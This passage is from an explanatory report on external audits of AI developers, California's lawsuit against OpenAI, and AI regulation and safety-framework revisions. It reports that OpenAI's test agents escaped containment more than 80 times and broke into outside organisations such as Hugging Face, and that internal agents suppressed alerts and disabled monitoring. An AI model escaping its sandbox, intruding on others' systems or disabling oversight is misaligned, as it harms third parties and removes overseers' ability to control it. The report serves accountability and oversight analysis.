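OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing its main safety claims.

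This defence has some merit. AI companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals, and Anthropic, whose access terms are broader, also keeps its architectures from METR. But OpenAI could have used standards that others had already proposed. METR wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, and OpenAI cited METR's wider proposal in a footnote when it chose a narrower one.

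The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If all four assessors did the same, readers could compare their access, independence and freedom to publish without piecing the terms together from separate announcements. Readers would still have to check whether the documented conditions met the standard.

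*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of audit, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking. OpenAI's pilots seem closest to the lower end because they last weeks or months, cover selected models and rely heavily on records that OpenAI supplies. An assessor in that position has a fair chance of noticing a badly designed test, but might well not notice if managers deleted embarrassing transcripts before handing over the rest.

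The lack of a standard can explain why the terms differ across four contracts, but it doesn't adequately explain why they fall short of employee-like access, because Altman set that measure himself.

### Assessing a company instead of a training run

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a broader approach that did not require a team on site for months. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several AI developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then wrote a public report after the developers approved what non-public information it could disclose.

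METR assessed the companies as a whole rather than any single model release, and it designed the assessment to be repeated at regular intervals. This suits failures like the one in July, which mainly involved an unreleased model, because an evaluation done only before launch would have come too late. Regular reviews also make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient time to be assessed, or to avoid scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model for its own use.

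The Frontier Risk Report, however, relied on what participants chose to tell METR, and they controlled which of their secrets became public. The November agreements allow closer scrutiny in a few areas. METR's team can search transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company missed, but finding none would be evidence only about that run. Judging OpenAI as a company would require both kinds of evidence, along with some check on whether it keeps its promises.

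### Apollo's public complaint

The limits of the agreements caused a public dispute within three weeks. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had interpreted the entire assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, says outside experts thought this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their developers' aims.

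Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were under way. OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

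The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI had described access only for the first stage of Apollo's work, on training, and a narrow start could be consistent with wider access later. But Apollo can't tell from the records of one training run, however large, whether models attempted subversion during months of work inside OpenAI, one of the claims it agreed to assess. Nightingale called the access "insufficient" in a memo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

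None of the four assessors appears to have published findings by early December. Transluce was just beginning its six weeks, and Apollo had set no public date for its report. The only completed pilot was the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring software.

Neither Meinke nor Chen has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused. Apollo's agreement allows it to explain the limits of its access in its reports, so it could state there exactly what it asked for and did not get. Meinke's early complaint is some evidence of Apollo's independence, because it risked the goodwill that further access depends on.

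## What AI law does with a developer's record

OpenAI's outside assessors can report that the company refused them something, but they can't make it hand anything over, as a court can. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with the assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. CNA reported that this was the first lawsuit by a state over the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents. The state has not proved any of its allegations.

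### California's two claims

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI broke this law by making misleading statements about its testing and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

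The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI knew. California argues that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it understood the danger. OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Yet the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

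If OpenAI's managers knew that agents were getting out and kept assuring the public of strict controls, that was an integrity failure. If the news never reached them, it was a competence failure, as OpenAI's own account presents it. The state doesn't have to establish which it was to win on this point, because a business practice can count as fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. But readers of OpenAI's next system card do need to know which it was. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, which none of the assessors can do.

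The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the argument is that unsafe testing could do more damage to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users than it is worth to society. The company's record matters here as evidence of future harm. A court order to end a nuisance addresses a continuing danger, so California has good reason to cite what happened after July. OpenAI can cite its repairs, but a research model got online again in September, after the first round of repairs.

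### More than 80 losses of control

In his public statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, that number came from OpenAI, which had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK pointed out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without details of each case. An agent that reached the internet for a minute and an agent that took over a server might each count as one loss of control. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the two figures are compatible because one incident can affect several organisations. Readers cannot compare the 80 with the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records, because Anthropic was counting cases in which a model entered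 a real organisation's systems. A developer that counted every escape from a test environment would report more incidents even if its models behaved the same.

Bonta had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI responded with only "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

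OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied in a statement to the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address misaligned behaviour (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

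Both sides could be right about the facts, because OpenAI has published a good deal about one incident but may have given the state very little information about the other 80 or so.

Pusateri also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But while the objection might excuse OpenAI for having had an incident, it wouldn't answer a claim that OpenAI described its own monitoring inaccurately.

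At least one detail in the complaint is doubtful. The state writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the timeline published over the summer, an internal security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents on 19 July. Correcting this would help OpenAI a little, though the company still noticed days late.

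### Evidence that the developer supplied

Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. The Associated Press notes that, besides the figure of 80, Bonta cited OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited OpenAI research from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

A lawyer at another AI company could conclude from this that publishing less is safer. In the worked example, readers benefit when reliable developers disclose their failures much more often than unreliable ones do. If disclosure mainly produces evidence for lawsuits, reliable developers may disclose less, and readers will find it harder to tell the two apart. But California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so silence is legally risky too. Courts could reduce the problem by lowering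 penalties for developers that disclose promptly and completely, much as the FDA said it would consider cooperation when deciding penalties.

Other states are making a similar argument about a different product. On 14 October eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

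### What the state wants the court to order

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

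The request that could affect future models is for an injunction, a court order to change how the company works. A court could, for instance, require OpenAI to have an outsider confirm that a test environment is sealed before each hacking test. Such an order would impose a condition on later evaluations because of a past failure, as the consent decree did for Ranbaxy. But the case may take years, or end in a settlement in which OpenAI admits nothing. In a newsletter the following Sunday, Bonta repeated that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

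### SB 53 and the cost of a false statement

California also has a law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The first page of the complaint does not cite it, although the state can use the Unfair Competition Law to pursue violations of other laws.

SB 53's narrow definition of reportable incidents may help explain why Bonta needed a subpoena to ask about the 80 losses of control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Developers must also report a model that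 deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether July's agents fit that description. Most of the 80 losses of control probably didn't have to be reported under SB 53.

Even reported incidents add little to a developer's public record. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that the office must publish from 2027 will be anonymised. A customer could learn that six critical incidents occurred in a year but not that one company had five of them.

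The law's ban on false statements is more useful to readers. Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances" are exempt.

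SB 53 indirectly holds a developer with a record of failure to a higher standard in its next card, because a past failure changes what the developer can reasonably claim. Suppose Tessel checks its test environments carefully and writes in the card for Tessel-3 that they have no internet access. If it overlooked an open connection, the exception may well protect it. Suppose Tessel-3 then escapes through that connection, and Tessel copies the same sentence into the card for Tessel-4 without checking again. Tessel now knows that its checks can fail, so it will have much more trouble calling the statement reasonable.

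Otherwise, the law only imposes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't stop Tessel from releasing its next model or require it to repeat a test under someone else's supervision. The state has no equivalent of the FDA's power to stop reviewing a distrusted company's applications, because developers don't need its approval to release a model.

### New York, Illinois and the White House

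New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A past violation therefore raises the maximum penalty if the developer violates the act again, but a company that violated the act with one model can still release its next on the same terms as its competitors.

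The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer's record could have mattered a great deal to a court applying that rule, because a company whose last model escaped has more to explain when it claims the next one is safe. The final version, which follows California's law closely, dropped the ban.

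Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can examine things that readers of a card can't, such as whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework. But a yearly schedule fits poorly with frequent releases. If auditors visit Tessel every March and the company releases a model in April, they may not examine the decision to release it for 11 months. Requiring an extra audit after a serious incident would connect the audit more directly to the next release.

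The voluntary White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed in September also provides for outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that broke it would risk only its reputation.

### The Commission's power to test a model itself

The EU AI Act comes closest to letting a regulator respond to a developer's doubtful record by testing its model again. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and information. If these aren't enough to assess whether the developer is complying with the act, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from its scientific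 panel. The developer has to provide access, which can include source code.

If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. Article 93 also lets it ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Under these articles, a past failure does not automatically trigger a test. The Commission must first decide that a company's answers are inadequate or that a risk needs investigating, and it could reasonably consider the company's record in either decision. If Tessel had given officials a false score for Tessel-3, they would have a strong reason to run the virology test on Tessel-4 themselves instead of accepting another document. Tessel could keep selling the model in the meantime, whereas a drug company has to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug.

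The fines are also much larger than California's. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request, and refusing access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. That gives Tessel a reason to answer questions fully, which it seems to have lacked in California if Bonta's account is right.

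Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires them to assess their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks from their models are not acceptable. This is the clearest case in these rules of a past failure changing what a developer must do next, although the developer carries out the assessment itself.

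### Promises that change between versions

Laws that penalise broken promises give developers a reason to promise less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Developers often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

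A developer can also remove a commitment from its safety framework before acting against it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify any material modification. The EU code requires a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether readers could tell from such explanations what had changed.

Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies, tracing 710 commitments from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, which models a commitment covered, what result would trigger it, or how strongly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions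 in the sample. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes.

The last column of the table uses an invented case in which Tessel first promises that outside biologists "will" examine every model and later says only that they "may".

| What readers could learn from the developer's explanation | Changes | Share | What Tessel might have written |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% | "Outside review is now optional" |
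| That something in this area had changed | 134 | 34% | "We updated our approach to outside review" |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% | No mention of outside review |

Across all 12 revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers did not fully identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

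Google DeepMind originally set one of its thresholds at a model "substantially accelerating" AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's largest revision, in February, dropped its pledge to pause. The company explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, but it did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes, including 27 that it gave no sign of. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

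These results don't show that anyone broke the law, because a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu argues that this is the weakness of both rules. The share of changes that developers did not fully identify was 60 percent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

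The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the changes, and no other person coded them independently. Claude's coding might have been biased in Anthropic's favour, although the figures for Anthropic's two traced revisions, 56 and 67 percent, are close to the average. Most disagreements between coders were about the line between the first two rows of the table. The result also depends on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, the share that developers did not fully identify fell from 64 to 49 percent.

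A developer's current framework doesn't show deleted promises, which is a problem for anyone judging the developer's record. If Tessel quietly makes outside review optional in May and releases Tessel-5 without that review in June, it has broken no commitment, and someone who checks the release against the current framework will find nothing wrong. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing all edits would work nearly as well, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, though not for the largest.

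### How a safety ranking counts incidents

Outside groups also grade developers, and buyers and journalists may be more likely to consult these grades than a statute. The best-known ranking is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues describe a version with 33 indicators in six areas. The institute collects evidence from public sources and a survey of the companies, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades.

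The index has no fixed deduction for an incident. One indicator covers whether a company reports serious incidents and notifies governments, so a developer can gain credit for disclosing a failure. When the experts grade a company's risk assessment or governance, they decide whether and by how much to mark it down for the failure itself.

In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, received a D or D-. These grades predate the summer's break-ins, so a buyer who consulted them in August 2026 would have learned nothing about how either company responded to the break-ins.

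Stelling and colleagues object that most such assessments choose their criteria without drawing explicitly on risk management in older industries, and that a broad index can't examine any one area in much depth. Averaging also dilutes a failure in one area. If an incident cuts Tessel's grade in one of six equally weighted areas from a B to an F (3 points to 0), its overall score falls by only half a point, which it could regain with better documentation elsewhere. A buyer who plans to run Tessel's agents on its own network would do better to look at the grade for the area in which Tessel failed.
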